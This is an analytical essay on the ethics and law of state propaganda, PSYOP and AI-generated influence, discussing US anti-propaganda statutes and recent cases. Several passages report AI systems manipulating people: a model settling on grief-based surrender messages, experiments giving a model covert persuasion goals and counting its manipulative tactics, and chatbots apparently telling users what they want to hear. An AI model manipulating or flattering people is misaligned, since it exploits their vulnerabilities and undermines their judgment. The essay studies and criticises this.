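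Judgment is weak when a person's response is out of proportion to the reasons in front of him, as it may be after three nights awake or in the first days of grief. Love of one's mother and fear of death on a battlefield are not weaknesses of judgment. So a reviewer could ask whether the message would still work on the same man if he were rested and knew why he had received it. The message about the roads and the doctor would still work, but the one about the funeral might not.

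Definitions of manipulation that require intent are hard to apply to AI. If an officer tells a model to obtain as many surrenders as possible, it might settle by trial and error on messages about dead relatives, even though nobody chose to exploit grief. Michael Klenk's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, handles this case well because it treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer does not care whether the method shows people any reasons. By that standard, the officer is responsible for setting the goal without checking how the model met it. A rule for governments should adopt the same standard so that officials cannot use automation as an excuse.

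### Why a state wrongs the people it manipulates

The usual argument against state manipulation rests on autonomy, a person's capacity to govern his or her own life:

1. People are entitled to form their beliefs by their own judgment.
2. Manipulation defeats that judgment.
3. No aim of a state, short of an emergency, outweighs the entitlement.
4. Therefore a state that manipulates people wrongs them, except in an emergency.

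Few would reject the entitlement outright, but it may not hold between enemies. Skerker argues that people can waive their right to honest dealing by joining a contest in which trickery is part of the game, as poker players do, and that soldiers have done so. This reasoning fits volunteers better than conscripts, who did not choose to join. Even so, it would be odd if an army could lawfully shoot a conscript but wronged him by using his fears to make him surrender. Civilians have not waived the right, so the argument for the entitlement applies fully to them.

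Sarah Buss denies that manipulation defeats anyone's judgment. She points out that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that manipulators usually rely on this. Massimo Renzo accepts this but draws the opposite conclusion, because he thinks the manipulator takes over someone's power to reason and uses it for the manipulator's own ends. Renzo's view seems more convincing, since people who believe a lie also make their own choices, and nobody thinks that makes lying harmless to their judgment.

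The claim about emergencies is the easiest to abuse. Philosophers often imagine an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, and most would forgive the interrogator. But governments at war tend to use the word "emergency" too broadly. It should mean a specific, imminent harm that manipulation would probably prevent and milder methods would not. The interrogator's case may meet that test, but a campaign that might shift a city's opinion by a percentage point over several months does not.

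Skerker similarly concludes that it is presumptively wrong for a liberal state to manipulate people who have neither waived nor forfeited their rights. He is more lenient where the manipulation serves people's own interests or gets them to do their duty. That exception looks too generous for foreign propaganda, since nearly every government believes foreigners would be better off agreeing with it. His warning about emotions is more useful. He distrusts appeals to hatred, fear or resentment even in a good cause, because whoever stirs up these emotions can't easily control what follows.

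### Three replies on behalf of the manipulator

A PSYOP writer has to frame a message somehow, but can avoid choosing a frame because it stops people thinking. Defenders of official "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, say that all communication frames its subject. For example, a surgeon has to describe an operation by either its 90% survival rate or its 10% death rate, and patients are more likely to agree when they hear the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this doesn't justify using whichever frame works best by comparing framing to bumping into people in a crowded subway car. Some bumping is unavoidable, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door. Where there is room, the writer can give both figures.

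The objection that manipulation may replace killing is harder to answer. *Should Weaponised Moral Enhancement Replace Lethal Aggression in War?* compares an attack that foreseeably kills most of a village's innocent inhabitants with a harmless intervention that dissuades the enemy from fighting. It also offers the reply that if the Axis powers had possessed a chemical that made Nazism attractive, many Allied soldiers might have preferred to be shot. But that reply depends on an extreme change to a person's values. The soldier who surrenders for his mother's sake keeps the same values and survives, so the objection largely succeeds for enemy soldiers.

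The argument that messages replace violence doesn't apply to civilians whom nobody was about to kill. Messages to soldiers don't always replace violence either. Russian soldiers received some of the "I Want to Live" messages on the day Ukraine began an offensive on Russian territory, and the Irregular Warfare Initiative describes the project as a way to bolster Ukraine's armed campaign. Each surrender may still save a life, but a commander who claims that messages replace violence should be able to name the attack they made unnecessary.

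When a government manipulates its own people every day, that does not justify a foreign power in manipulating them too, even to restore the balance. Skerker allows people to deceive a deceiver when that is necessary to stop him violating rights, but here the deceiver is the government and the targets are its victims. Manipulating the victims in the opposite direction does not give them back their own judgment. They lack accurate information and a chance to compare sources, and an outside government can supply both honestly.

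### The right to freedom of thought

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought, a right that seems well suited to this problem. States may not limit it even in a public emergency, which makes it stricter than the argument from autonomy. But hardly anybody has worked out what the right covers, as Shaheed (2021) explains in *Freedom of thought*. More than 100 national constitutions recognise it, yet the UN's Human Rights Committee has nearly always decided cases on other grounds. Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, made the first attempt within the UN to set out the right's content.

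The people who drafted the right did not mean it to forbid ordinary persuasion. Shaheed suggests separating persuasion from manipulation by asking whether the person consented, whether a reasonable person would notice the influence, whether the influencer exploits an imbalance of power, and whether there is harm. The soldier did not consent to the message about his mother, could not tell why he had received it, and was dealing with an army that had read his letters. Harm is doubtful, since surrendering may save him. Shaheed reports that some experts treat harm as necessary for manipulation and others as only an aggravating factor. Consistent with the first view, the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities only where significant harm results or is likely, as Akbulut and colleagues note. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

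Khan goes further than Shaheed, arguing that freedom of opinion, a closely related right, is also absolute in wartime and that microtargeting violates it. Microtargeting means using personal data to decide what an individual or small group sees online. Her claim is too broad, because a ministry also uses personal data this way when it sends a flood warning only to phones in the threatened valley. An absolute right has no exceptions for harmless cases, so lawyers have to define it narrowly enough that it doesn't prohibit them.

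One further obstacle is that the law of war, as Khan acknowledges, permits propaganda, ruses and other attempts to weaken an enemy's will, although human rights law applies at the same time and may be stricter. Another is that the Covenant obliges a state to respect the rights of people in its territory and under its jurisdiction, which the Human Rights Committee extends to people under the state's effective control abroad. Nobody has settled whether a woman who reads a foreign army's message on her phone is under that army's effective control. Khan suggests that control over her rights might be enough. Until a court agrees, she probably has no remedy against the foreign state, and any protection will have to come from limits that governments adopt for themselves.

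### Messages built from a person's data

A government could forbid its forces to use any personal data in influence operations. This rule would be simple to state, but it would forbid some harmless messages and permit some bad ones.

Suppose a mediator uses phone locations to send people news of a ceasefire in their own dialect. This helps them understand the news and exploits no weakness. The only worry is that they may think a neighbour wrote it. Skerker describes a PSYOP team that writes social media posts from thousands of miles away and makes them appear to come from local people, so that civilians feel safe opposing insurgents. The problem there is the false source, which a rule about sponsorship can address.

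Whether a message fitted to a person's fear is manipulative depends partly on what the fear is and how the sender knows of it. People who live beside a minefield are afraid of mines, and a warning tells them where not to walk. Suppose instead that a model reads a woman's private messages, infers that she dreads losing custody of her children, and sends her one story after another about families that insurgents have broken up. Even if all the stories are true, she has no more reason than her neighbours to oppose the insurgents. The rule should forbid this as manipulation, because the model is exploiting the subject on which she is least able to think calmly.

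Companies may already have tools of this kind. Shaheed repeats reports that Facebook claimed it could identify when children felt "worthless", and that finance apps in Kenya mined phone data to predict when users were most vulnerable to predatory credit offers. Researchers disagree about how well such targeting works. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which messages fitted to a psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, whereas the large British experiments found that personal details added almost nothing. The case for banning governments from exploiting private weaknesses does not depend on who is right, because the objection to the practice is stronger if it works, and a government loses nothing by giving it up if it doesn't.

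Data about a soldier can also be used to reach people who are not soldiers. Just Security's *Honey, I'm Hacked* examines how hackers calling themselves the Ukrainian Cyber Resistance got into a Russian colonel's email and learned his address, date of birth and vaccination status. They then sent fabricated emails to airmen's wives, who unwittingly gave away personal information. Whatever their husbands had done, the wives had not joined a fight in which deception is an accepted tactic.

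The last case is a message aimed at a named critic, such as a journalist who has exposed the campaign's fake accounts. US Special Operations Command has shown interest in targeting critics, so the case is realistic. A government may answer the journalist in public, in its own name and with arguments. It should not compile a file on him and send him private messages, even if every message is true and polite. A person who learns that a foreign army has been studying him has good reason to be frightened, and so does anyone else who was about to speak up. This is closer to coercion than to manipulation, so a rule against exploiting weaknesses would not cover it. In *Operating AI in the Gray Zone*, Plummer (2025), a former Pentagon official, objects on similar grounds to using models built for targeting enemy ships on "voters, dissidents, or markets". Plummer also opposes using AI to target the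 psychological vulnerabilities of foreign diplomats.

Precise targeting has a respectable argument in its favour. HCSS's *Balancing act* (2023), a Dutch study of behavioural influence in military operations, starts from the principles of distinction, necessity and proportionality that govern the use of force. Distinction means telling soldiers from civilians, which data can help with. A surrender appeal sent only to phones in the trenches will trouble fewer civilians than a radio broadcast.

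The limit should therefore be reworded to say that a government may use personal data to choose who receives a message and in what language, but not to find a weakness to exploit, and that it should not single people out because they criticise it. This limit should be absolute for civilians, including soldiers' families. For enemy soldiers in combat, the rule about weaknesses should apply by default, but a senior commander should be able to set it aside to save lives.

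An inspector could enforce much of this by checking which data a unit gave its model. The unit would struggle to justify including medical records or a list of debts. Live conversation is harder to police because a person may mention a divorce in passing and the model can use it at once, so somebody has to test how the model behaves.

### Can anyone measure it?

Hewitt and colleagues propose DeliberationBench as a test of whether a chatbot's influence is acceptable. It compares average changes of opinion after chatbot conversations with those in four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, across 65 proposals on subjects such as tax, voting, energy and chatbots. People who disagree about tax can still accept this test if they agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to change minds.

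The match between chats and polls disappeared among people who had only chatted about travel, so it seems to come from discussing the policies. But the polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while the chats barely changed it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models were telling people what they wanted to hear, though they did not test this.

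The benchmark has a basic fault as a test for manipulation because it compares people's final opinions, not the methods used to change them. Suppose a poll raised support for nuclear power by one point. A model that explained the safety record and a model that terrified people about blackouts would score the same if each also raised support by one point. A model that argued honestly against nuclear power would score worse than either. Hewitt and colleagues accept that similar results may come from different mechanisms, and they advise against training models to match the polls. An average can also hide the fact that a model treated a few people very badly.

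Using the benchmark in wartime would be even harder. All the data come from Americans, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. Facts change faster in a war, and deliberative polls can't be held at the front. In a country at peace, the benchmark could help detect problems with a chatbot that the government offers to the public. If the chatbot kept moving opinion in the opposite direction from the polls, someone should find out why.

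Akbulut and colleagues come closer to measuring what the limit forbids. In nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, they gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, such as winning people over to one side of a policy question. In one version they told it to use manipulative tactics. In another they gave no such instruction and told it not to deceive. They counted the manipulative tactics in its replies and separately measured how much people's beliefs and actions changed, compared with people who had read one-sided information cards.

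The number of tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed, which makes it harder to forecast harm from a model's transcripts. This is less of a problem for a limit based on autonomy, because trying to get round someone's judgment is wrong even when the attempt fails. A government could have independent testers run a system under its real instructions, count the tactics, and refuse to deploy the system if it used them above a set rate. The testers would have to repeat the work for each audience, since the results differed between countries. They would also have to agree in advance which appeals to fear count as manipulative. Otherwise, the warning about the minefield would count against the system as heavily as the stories about lost children.

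## Limits on propaganda aimed at a state's own citizens

A government wrongs anyone it manipulates, including foreigners. Deceiving its own citizens is a further wrong, because they are supposed to decide whether it stays in office. This is the main reason democracies that allow propaganda abroad restrict it at home.

### The argument from self-government

In a democracy, citizens judge their government, chiefly by voting, and they can judge it well only if they can learn what it has done and what other people honestly think of it. The government has a stake in that judgment, and it has more staff, money and inside knowledge than almost anyone else who informs citizens. If it shapes their beliefs by hidden or dishonest means, it undermines their ability to judge it, and winning the next election no longer shows that it deserved to win.

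A government that hides that it wrote a message does harm even if the message is true, because it takes away people's reason to discount it. People discount self-praise, just as they gave less weight to ChatGPT's arguments in one experiment when they believed it was politically biased. Dishonest methods also do harm when the government signs the message, because few citizens can check a photograph or a statistic for themselves.

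Propaganda that wrongs a state's own citizens does so even if it fails, as manipulation does. Similarly, a litigant who slips a forged letter into the judge's papers has wronged the court even if the judge never reads it.

AI makes it much easier for a government to fake public support. Citizens and politicians both treat the opinions of other citizens as evidence. A ministry that wanted ten thousand messages of support once had to find supporters to send them, but a model can write them overnight, each in a different voice. Legislators who read them would be misled about what the public wants.

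These limits still allow a government to argue for its policies. Citizens can't judge a tax law they have never heard of, and they would hear only one side if a ministry never answered its critics. A separate objection is that taxpayers who oppose the government have to pay for its advertising. That objection applies to open propaganda too, and it helps explain why American law restricts some messages that the government openly issues as its own.

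### Health and safety campaigns

The simplest version of the limit, that a government should not aim influence operations at its own citizens, is too broad. Taken literally, it would forbid seat-belt advertisements, which hardly anyone wants to ban. These advertisements are acceptable because viewers know the government made them and the claims about crashes are true.

The objection is harder to answer when people ignore the health ministry. They may be the ones who most need a vaccine, and a message that seemed to come from a neighbour might save lives that a signed one could not. But the official who decides that lives are at stake would also be deciding that nobody outside can check the message. Secrecy protects harmful health messages equally well, as it did in the US military's campaign against Chinese vaccines in the Philippines. The ministry can usually reach these people honestly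 by paying doctors or clergy they trust and having them disclose the payment.

David Pugliese reported in the Ottawa Citizen in September 2021 that the Canadian Joint Operations Command, which runs most of Canada's military missions, had drawn up a plan in 2020 to influence Canadians during the pandemic. The planners drew on techniques that the forces had used in the Afghan war, and they wanted to reinforce the government's messages and prevent civil disobedience. Ministers had not asked for the plan and the cabinet had not authorised it. General Jonathan Vance, then chief of the defence staff, stopped it. Daniel Gosselin, a retired major-general, investigated and found that the command's staff had dismissed other officers' concerns.

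Slowing an epidemic is a good aim, but civil disobedience is a political act, and preventing it is not a health measure. The Canadian planners moved from one aim to the other without a decision by anyone elected. The American practice of putting a civilian agency in charge of PSYOP soldiers' hurricane messages provides better civilian control. The Canadian planners were also using methods meant for adversaries. Their plan needed enough people that some of them objected. With AI, a much smaller team could have begun before anyone else knew.

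A government should be allowed to campaign to change its own citizens' beliefs or behaviour only in its own name and with claims and images that it has good reason to think are true. Its armed forces should take part only when a civilian authority asks them to and approves the messages.

### The American rules

The United States has no single law of this kind. It has four narrower ones, which Congress passed at different times for different agencies.

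| Rule | Whom it binds | What it forbids | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith-Mundt Act of 1948, as amended | The State Department and the US Agency for Global Media | Using their funds to influence public opinion in the United States | Every other agency |
| 10 U.S.C. 2241a | The Department of Defense | Spending on publicity or propaganda within the United States that no law specifically authorises | Civilian agencies |
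| Section 718 for fiscal 2026 | All agencies that spend money from Congress, and their contractors | Much the same, across the government | Campaigns that private donors pay for |
| 50 U.S.C. 3093(f) | Whoever carries out covert action | Covert action meant to influence American politics, opinion, policies or media | Open messages, and military activities outside the definition of covert action |

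The Smith-Mundt Act is the best known of these limits and probably the most misunderstood. It authorised the State Department to tell foreigners about the United States, and in 1972 and 1985 Congress tightened the restrictions on distributing that material at home. Congress relaxed those restrictions in a 2012 amendment that took effect in 2013. The State Department and the Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, may now give Americans, on request, material they have already released abroad.

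The amendment lifted the ban on domestic distribution but kept a ban on using the two agencies' funds to influence American opinion. The amended text explicitly limits that restriction to the two agencies, and the Act had never bound the Pentagon or the CIA. Critics often describe the amendment as the legalisation of domestic propaganda. In an October 2025 press release, *Rep. Massie Introduces Bill to Protect Americans from Federally Funded Propaganda*, the Office of Rep. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, quotes him as saying that it "ended a prohibition on the federal government exposing American audiences to its propaganda", which is about half right.

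The armed forces have had their own permanent rule since October 2009, a single sentence in the U.S. Code under the heading *Prohibition on use of funds for publicity or propaganda purposes*. It does not define propaganda or specify whether "within the United States" refers to where the audience is, where the work is done or both. The difference matters a good deal when a soldier in North Carolina writes a post for readers in Manila. In 2015 Congress added a specific ban on paying for tributes to soldiers at sporting events, which spectators could easily have taken for the team's own idea. Congress evidently did not trust the general rule to prevent such tributes.

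The broadest rule is a ban on propaganda that Congress has to keep renewing. *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda*, by Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, explains that the ban has appeared in spending laws since 1951. The current version, section 718 of the Financial Services and General Government Appropriations Act for fiscal 2026, covers money spent "directly or indirectly, including by private contractor", so an agency can't escape it by hiring an advertising firm or an AI company. The paper adds that under similar restrictions even a single dollar or one retweet counts. Such a low threshold is useful because AI can reduce the cost of a fake picture to almost nothing.

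The covert-action statute forbids any covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". It is the only one of the four that depends on both secrecy and intent. An operation aimed at Pakistan that happened to mislead Americans would not violate it. The statute also does not cover unattributed psychological operations that fall under the exemption for traditional military activities, though the military's own spending rule still applies to them.

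On paper, an agency that used AI to create thousands of imaginary Americans praising the president would break at least one of these laws. The law is less clear on messages the government signs, messages private donors fund, and messages written for foreigners that Americans also read. None of the four laws would obviously stop officials from asking friendly influencers to spread a false story for free, provided no government money went into making it.

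### What counts as propaganda

Congress never defined "propaganda", so the working definition comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. GAO recognises three kinds of illegal propaganda, and Protect Democracy cites decided cases for each.

Material is purely partisan if it has no connection to an agency's official duties or exists to help a party or candidate. In 2005 GAO objected to an Education Department contract for an analysis of news coverage because part of the analysis assessed whether "the Bush Administration/the GOP" appeared committed to education. The department had a legitimate interest in public views of its programmes, but not of the Republican Party.

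Self-aggrandisement means glorifying an agency or its officials. A 1986 case concerned a presidential advisory committee that hired a publicity expert, although its only legal function was to advise the president. *Propaganda*, a 2025 report from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, applies the category to giant banners on government buildings. The Agriculture Department had paid $16,400 for banners that included President Trump's portrait, and the Labor Department had paid about $6,000 for two banners, one of Trump and one of Theodore Roosevelt. Schiff is a Democrat and a longtime opponent of Trump, but the argument is good, because a portrait of the president gives the public no information about farm policy.

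Covert propaganda is material that an agency makes or pays for but that appears to come from an independent party. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) ruled against the White House's drug policy office, which had prepared finished news stories that local television stations broadcast as if they were ordinary journalism. In 2015 it ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency, which had written a message for supporters to post on their own social media accounts. Although the supporters knew the agency had written the message, their friends did not. Using an AI model to write a slightly different message for each supporter would be just as illegal, but the campaign would be much harder to notice.

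The executive branch accepts only part of this scheme. Bauer (2026), in *The Illegality of Trump's Taxpayer-Funded "Public Service Announcements"*, explains that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel endorsed the first two categories in 2004 but read the third more narrowly, so that content from a concealed source counts as covert propaganda only if it also advocates a viewpoint. If an agency ran a chatbot that posed as a retired soldier and gave veterans accurate information about their pensions, GAO would presumably call it covert propaganda, while the Office of Legal Counsel might not. The argument from self-government supports GAO's reading, because a veteran who trusts the imaginary soldier about pensions will also trust him later about the government's record.

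Bauer, who was White House counsel under Barack Obama, also points out that the first two categories depend on content, and only the third on concealment. An open label is therefore not a general defence. This became a practical question in September 2026, when the Trump administration began showing television advertisements that praised the president and carried the words "Paid for by the U.S. Government". One, "Final Battle", reused footage from his 2024 campaign. The dispute did not depend on AI, but it is the best recent test of the law on openly labelled messages.

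The Democratic National Committee sued, and in late October Judge Loren AliKhan found that it would probably succeed in showing that the spending broke the ban, as reported in Law360's *DC Judge Finds Trump Ads Likely Broke Propaganda Ban*. On 25 November she refused to extend her temporary order because the midterm elections were over and she saw no irreparable harm. She also wrote that nothing in her opinion should "cast doubt on the DNC's likelihood of success on the merits", according to Raw Story's *'Doubtful' judge buries a bombshell in ruling on Trump's government-funded ads* (2026). KSL's *Judge declines to issue a ban on taxpayer-funded, pro-Trump ads*, a copy of an Associated Press report, misreads the ruling when it says the Democrats had not shown that they were likely to win. A preliminary finding is weaker than a final judgment, but this one suggests that government propaganda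 can be unlawful even when the government signs it.

### A false picture on an official account

In January 2026, the account of Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer. The White House's official account then posted a realistic altered version in which she was crying. The administration's earlier AI images had mostly been cartoons, which people were unlikely to mistake for records of real events. When critics objected to the altered photograph, a deputy communications director replied that "the memes will continue" (Huamani, 2026, *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'*). David Rand, one of the researchers behind the British persuasion experiments, told Huamani that calling the picture a meme looked like an attempt to pass it off as a joke.

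The altered photograph probably falls outside all three of GAO's categories. It was not covert in the usual sense, because the White House posted it under its own name. It was not purely partisan, because it concerned a federal arrest and so had some connection to official business. Self-aggrandisement means glorifying an official, and the photograph degraded a critic. One could argue that humiliating an opponent makes the government look powerful, but that reads the category very broadly.

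The picture falls outside the ban mainly because none of the categories covers falsehood. Schiff's office notes that GAO even found television advertisements about changes to Medicare not to be purely partisan, although they overstated the benefits. This restraint is defensible, because if GAO could punish any false statement, an arm of Congress would be ruling on most of what a president says, and the two sides would fight over every statistic.

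A lawyer might still argue that the altered photograph falls into the third category, which in Protect Democracy's summary includes misleading the public about a material's origin as well as hiding an agency's sponsorship. Anyone who takes the photograph for a real one is wrong about its origin, because they believe a camera recorded tears that White House staff or their software added. But the decided cases concern material that seemed to come from an independent party. Extending them to a picture on the government's own account would be new law, and the Justice Department's narrower reading makes the executive branch less likely to accept it.

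A new rule about altered recordings would be better than extending an old one about authorship. An official account should not present an AI-made or AI-altered image as a record of a real event. Officials can follow this rule without settling any political argument, because they know whether they changed the picture. The rule would not apply to the cartoons. The argument from self-government also supports it, since people judge how their government treats those it arrests partly from pictures of the arrests.

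Some people may not recognise a realistic meme, which weakens a possible defence that everybody does. Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who generally praised the White House's social media work, told Huamani that people who spend their lives online would recognise the meme at once, but that "your grandparents" might not, because it looks real. He saw the resulting family conversation as an advantage. Because the White House account also addresses grandparents, their possible confusion is a reason for a rule about honesty to require a visible label.

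The same problem arises more widely at the Department of Homeland Security. The department uses Google's Veo 3 video generator, through a film-making tool called Flow, and Adobe Firefly to edit images, video and other public affairs material, according to an official inventory described in GovTech's *DHS Using Google and Adobe AI to Make Videos*. The inventory includes an estimate that the department had between 100 and 1,000 licences. Its immigration agencies had meanwhile posted heavily on social media, including recruiting advertisements, pictures of people they had arrested, and a post celebrating "Christmas after mass deportations".

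Using a video generator does not in itself break any propaganda rule. A recruiting advertisement with an invented scene of officers on a boat serves the same purpose as one with actors, and gives information the department is entitled to give. Whether generated or filmed, a video that celebrates deportations may be self-aggrandisement, depending on how much it tells viewers about the department's work. If the department gave a clip to an influencer who posted it without naming the source, that would be covert propaganda. But the rules do not cover a realistic video of a raid that never took place if the department posts it on its own account.

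The licences show that the department has the tools, but they don't show that any particular video is false. GovTech points out that outsiders can't tell which company's software made a clip or whether it involved AI. Adobe can attach a label, but the label is sometimes lost when people upload and share the file. A caption within the picture would be harder to lose. The department should also keep the original footage and a record of what the software changed, so that an inspector can settle any question about a video in a day.

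### Who can stop it

An agency that breaks these rules by spending money for a purpose Congress has forbidden also violates the Antideficiency Act, which prohibits agencies from spending money they do not legally have. An official who does this knowingly risks a $5,000 fine and two years in prison, according to Protect Democracy. Prosecutors appear never to have brought such a case. In practice, enforcement depends on the courts and on GAO, which can publish opinions but cannot punish anyone.

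GAO is slow to rule. On 14 May 2026, its decision *Department of Homeland Security* (2026) found that the department had broken the law in February 2022 by creating a Disinformation Governance Board. A senator had requested the ruling in May 2022, and the department had abolished the board by that August, before it ever met. The decision rested on a ban on reorganising the department without permission, so it does not settle what counts as illegal propaganda. It does confirm that a trivial amount of money can be enough for a violation. But a ruling that arrives four years late would do nothing about an altered photograph, which has its effect within a few days.

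GAO seems not to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 on an AI-made image, or on whether the propaganda ban covers one, though some requests were pending. In March, Thompson, Thanedar and McIver (2026), three House Democrats, asked GAO to widen an existing review of Department of Homeland Security videos to include one that told air travellers to expect long waits because of the "Democrat shutdown". The word "purely" in GAO's first category matters here, because an agency can add a partisan insult to a useful announcement and then cite the announcement in its defence.

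Courts can move faster, but they need a plaintiff whom the government has harmed. The watchdog group Common Cause and others sued in New York over the television advertisements. According to Hausmann's *Trump propaganda ads funded by taxpayers to stop, DHS says*, the Department of Homeland Security argued that the plaintiffs had no standing, meaning no injury of their own that would entitle them to sue. The department did not directly defend the advertisements' legality. Judge Jennifer Rochon nevertheless ordered the remaining advertisements off the air on 11 October. By then, the advertisements had run 13,972 times at an estimated cost of $12.6 million, according to the plaintiffs' figures in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Common Cause v. Department of Homeland Security* (2026).

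After the election, both judges declined to impose a lasting ban. The Justice Department argued that there was no threat of harm because the government had stopped paying for the advertisements (Dixon, 2026, *Democrats Lose Bid to Block Taxpayer-Funded Pro-Trump Ads*). The timing favours the government, which can run a campaign in the weeks before a vote, when it matters most, stop when a court objects, and then argue that the danger has passed. Officials had also found the money easily. They raised a fund for commemorating border security from $500,000 to $20.5 million on the day they received the request, according to Raw Story's report on the ruling.

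In that case, the administration argued that White House staff time spent making the advertisements could not break the spending laws, but AliKhan wrote that she was "doubtful". The propaganda ban would barely apply to AI-made images if the administration were right, because staff time is nearly their only cost. If AliKhan's doubt is correct, the altered photograph also used public money, and the remaining obstacle to applying the ban is that it has no category for such an image.

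Levy Armstrong's injury was more personal than any a political party can show, but she would struggle to win damages because federal law generally protects the government itself from libel suits. The most practical safeguards would therefore be a named official who approves each altered image before publication and an inspector who can order a correction within days. The correction should appear on the same account as the image so that it reaches the same followers.

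### Spillover and the intended audience

All four American rules depend on separating audiences inside the country from audiences outside it. That made sense when the government could point a radio transmitter at Cuba or drop leaflets on Afghanistan. But a social media post goes wherever the site's software and users send it. Americans follow foreign accounts, journalists quote those accounts, and some American citizens live abroad.

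Lawmakers could distinguish domestic from foreign propaganda in two ways. They could forbid only messages that officials intend for Americans, as the covert-action statute does. Officials could easily follow this rule but also abuse it, since a unit could write in English about American politics and name Manila in its paperwork as the target audience. Lawmakers could instead forbid any message that Americans see, but then the State Department could not have a website. Congress recognized this problem in 2012 and specified in the Smith-Mundt amendment that merely exposing Americans to material meant for foreigners does not break the law.

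A compromise based on audience share also fails. Suppose the military posts a message in two languages for people in the Philippines, and a rule allows no more than 5% of readers to be in the United States.

| Version | Readers | Share in the United States | American readers | Within the 5% rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 500,000 | 8% | 40,000 | No |
| Tagalog | 300,000 | 3% | 9,000 | Yes |

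The rule prohibits the English version but allows the Tagalog one. Yet most of the 9,000 would probably be Filipino Americans, who have the same right as other citizens to judge their government honestly. A rule based on averages gives less protection to Americans with relatives in the target country than to those who speak only English. AI translation makes this problem worse because it makes it practical for a unit to write in the language of every diaspora.

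A government can also do the opposite and show its own citizens a message addressed to foreigners. One of the five 2026 advertisements in the New York case was called "To the Great People of Iran". Judging by its title, it addressed Iranians, but the government paid to show it to American television viewers three or four weeks before an election. A rule based only on the audience named in the message would have allowed it.

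Intention should still count, because an official who sets out to influence Americans does something worse than one who fails to keep a foreign campaign from reaching them. But online, the rule can't depend on intention alone. Officials should also ask whether they could honestly publish the same message at home. If it is true and carries the government's name, it does little harm when Americans see it, and they may even benefit from learning what their government tells foreigners. If it is false or hides its source, the government should not put it anywhere that many of its citizens are likely to see it. That would rule out most fake accounts on the large social media sites, whether or not foreigners deserve equal protection. It would still allow a surrender appeal sent over an enemy's radio network, because hardly any American civilians would hear it.

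Massie's bill, H.R. 5704, *Repeal the Smith-Mundt Modernization Act of 2013* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would again forbid the State Department and the Agency for Global Media to distribute within the United States material they produce for foreign audiences. Journalists and members of Congress could examine the material on request. The National Archives would keep copies that the public could view only after 20 years, with a label naming the agency responsible.

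Much of this would work badly. The law already bars both agencies from spending money to influence American opinion. It is unclear how Voice of America could run a website for foreigners without distributing it to Americans. And a 20-year delay would make it harder for citizens to judge what their government says abroad, which the argument from self-government requires them to be able to do.

The one provision of the bill worth keeping would restrict the two agencies to official platforms when they address foreigners, which rules out fake accounts, websites and podcasts. Massie's release describes this as protection against covert accounts that target Americans, but the bill's text covers covert accounts aimed at anyone. It would therefore deal with hidden messages that spill over to Americans, without anyone having to prove who the intended audience was.

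Massie introduced the bill with Scott Perry, another Republican, on 8 October 2025, and the House sent it to its Foreign Affairs Committee the same day. It does not appear to have moved since, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Massie had also tried to attach the old ban to the 2026 defence bill, but by his account Speaker Mike Johnson blocked a vote. Even if H.R. 5704 passed, it would not bind the White House, the Department of Homeland Security, the CIA or the Pentagon, so it would not have covered the military's fake accounts in the Philippines.

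## Foreign and allied audiences

The American rules against domestic propaganda did little to protect the Filipinos who read the US military's posts about Chinese vaccines. Reuters found no evidence that the posts targeted Americans, so the campaign probably didn't break those rules. Whether this is a gap in the law depends on whether a government owes foreigners some of the honesty it owes its own citizens.

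### Whether the protection should stop at the border

The case for a border rule, which protects a government's own citizens from deception more than it protects foreigners, starts from accountability. A government must not deceive the people who decide whether it stays in office, and Filipinos don't vote in American presidential elections. They also have their own government to look after them. Most people accept, too, that a state may put its own citizens first.

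Accountability is a weaker argument for the border rule than it seems, because American voters can judge their government's actions abroad only if they know about them. The vaccine campaign began in spring 2020 and was under way when Americans voted that November, but they did not learn of it until June 2024. A rule that permits secret campaigns abroad therefore weakens the self-government at home that it is meant to protect.

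Foreign governments also protect their people poorly against a secret campaign. They can't warn people about fake accounts they haven't noticed, and some are the main source of the lies their people hear.

Putting one's own citizens first is not enough to justify the border rule. A government can defend serving its own people first, as the United States did with its vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed. But that does not entitle it to tell people in other countries, falsely, that their vaccines are dangerous.

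The opposing case is that foreigners need true beliefs just as much as citizens do and cannot vote out the government trying to influence them. Someone in Manila who is deciding about a vaccine needs the same facts as someone in Miami. The United States therefore has a duty not to deceive Filipinos, though not a duty to keep them informed, which is mostly their own government's job. The duty not to deceive is easy to fulfil, because a government can always do so by saying nothing.

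Lacking a vote does not by itself create a right. Filipinos can't vote out a foreign company's directors either, but they can sue the company, or their government can close its offices. Neither remedy was available against soldiers in Florida. Elections, auditors and courts correct some of a government's mistakes at home after the fact, but very little does this for foreigners, so limits that protect them have to take effect before the messages go out.

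Whether an audience is foreign or domestic still matters somewhat. A government that deceives its own voters commits an additional wrong that it does not commit when it deceives foreigners, and an army at war may deceive enemy forces. Neither point is a reason to deceive foreign civilians in peacetime.

### The campaign against Chinese vaccines

Christopher Bing and Joel Schectman of Reuters disclosed the campaign on 14 June 2024. Their investigation, which Interaksyon republished as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), drew on interviews with more than two dozen officials, contractors and researchers, and on technical data about the accounts.

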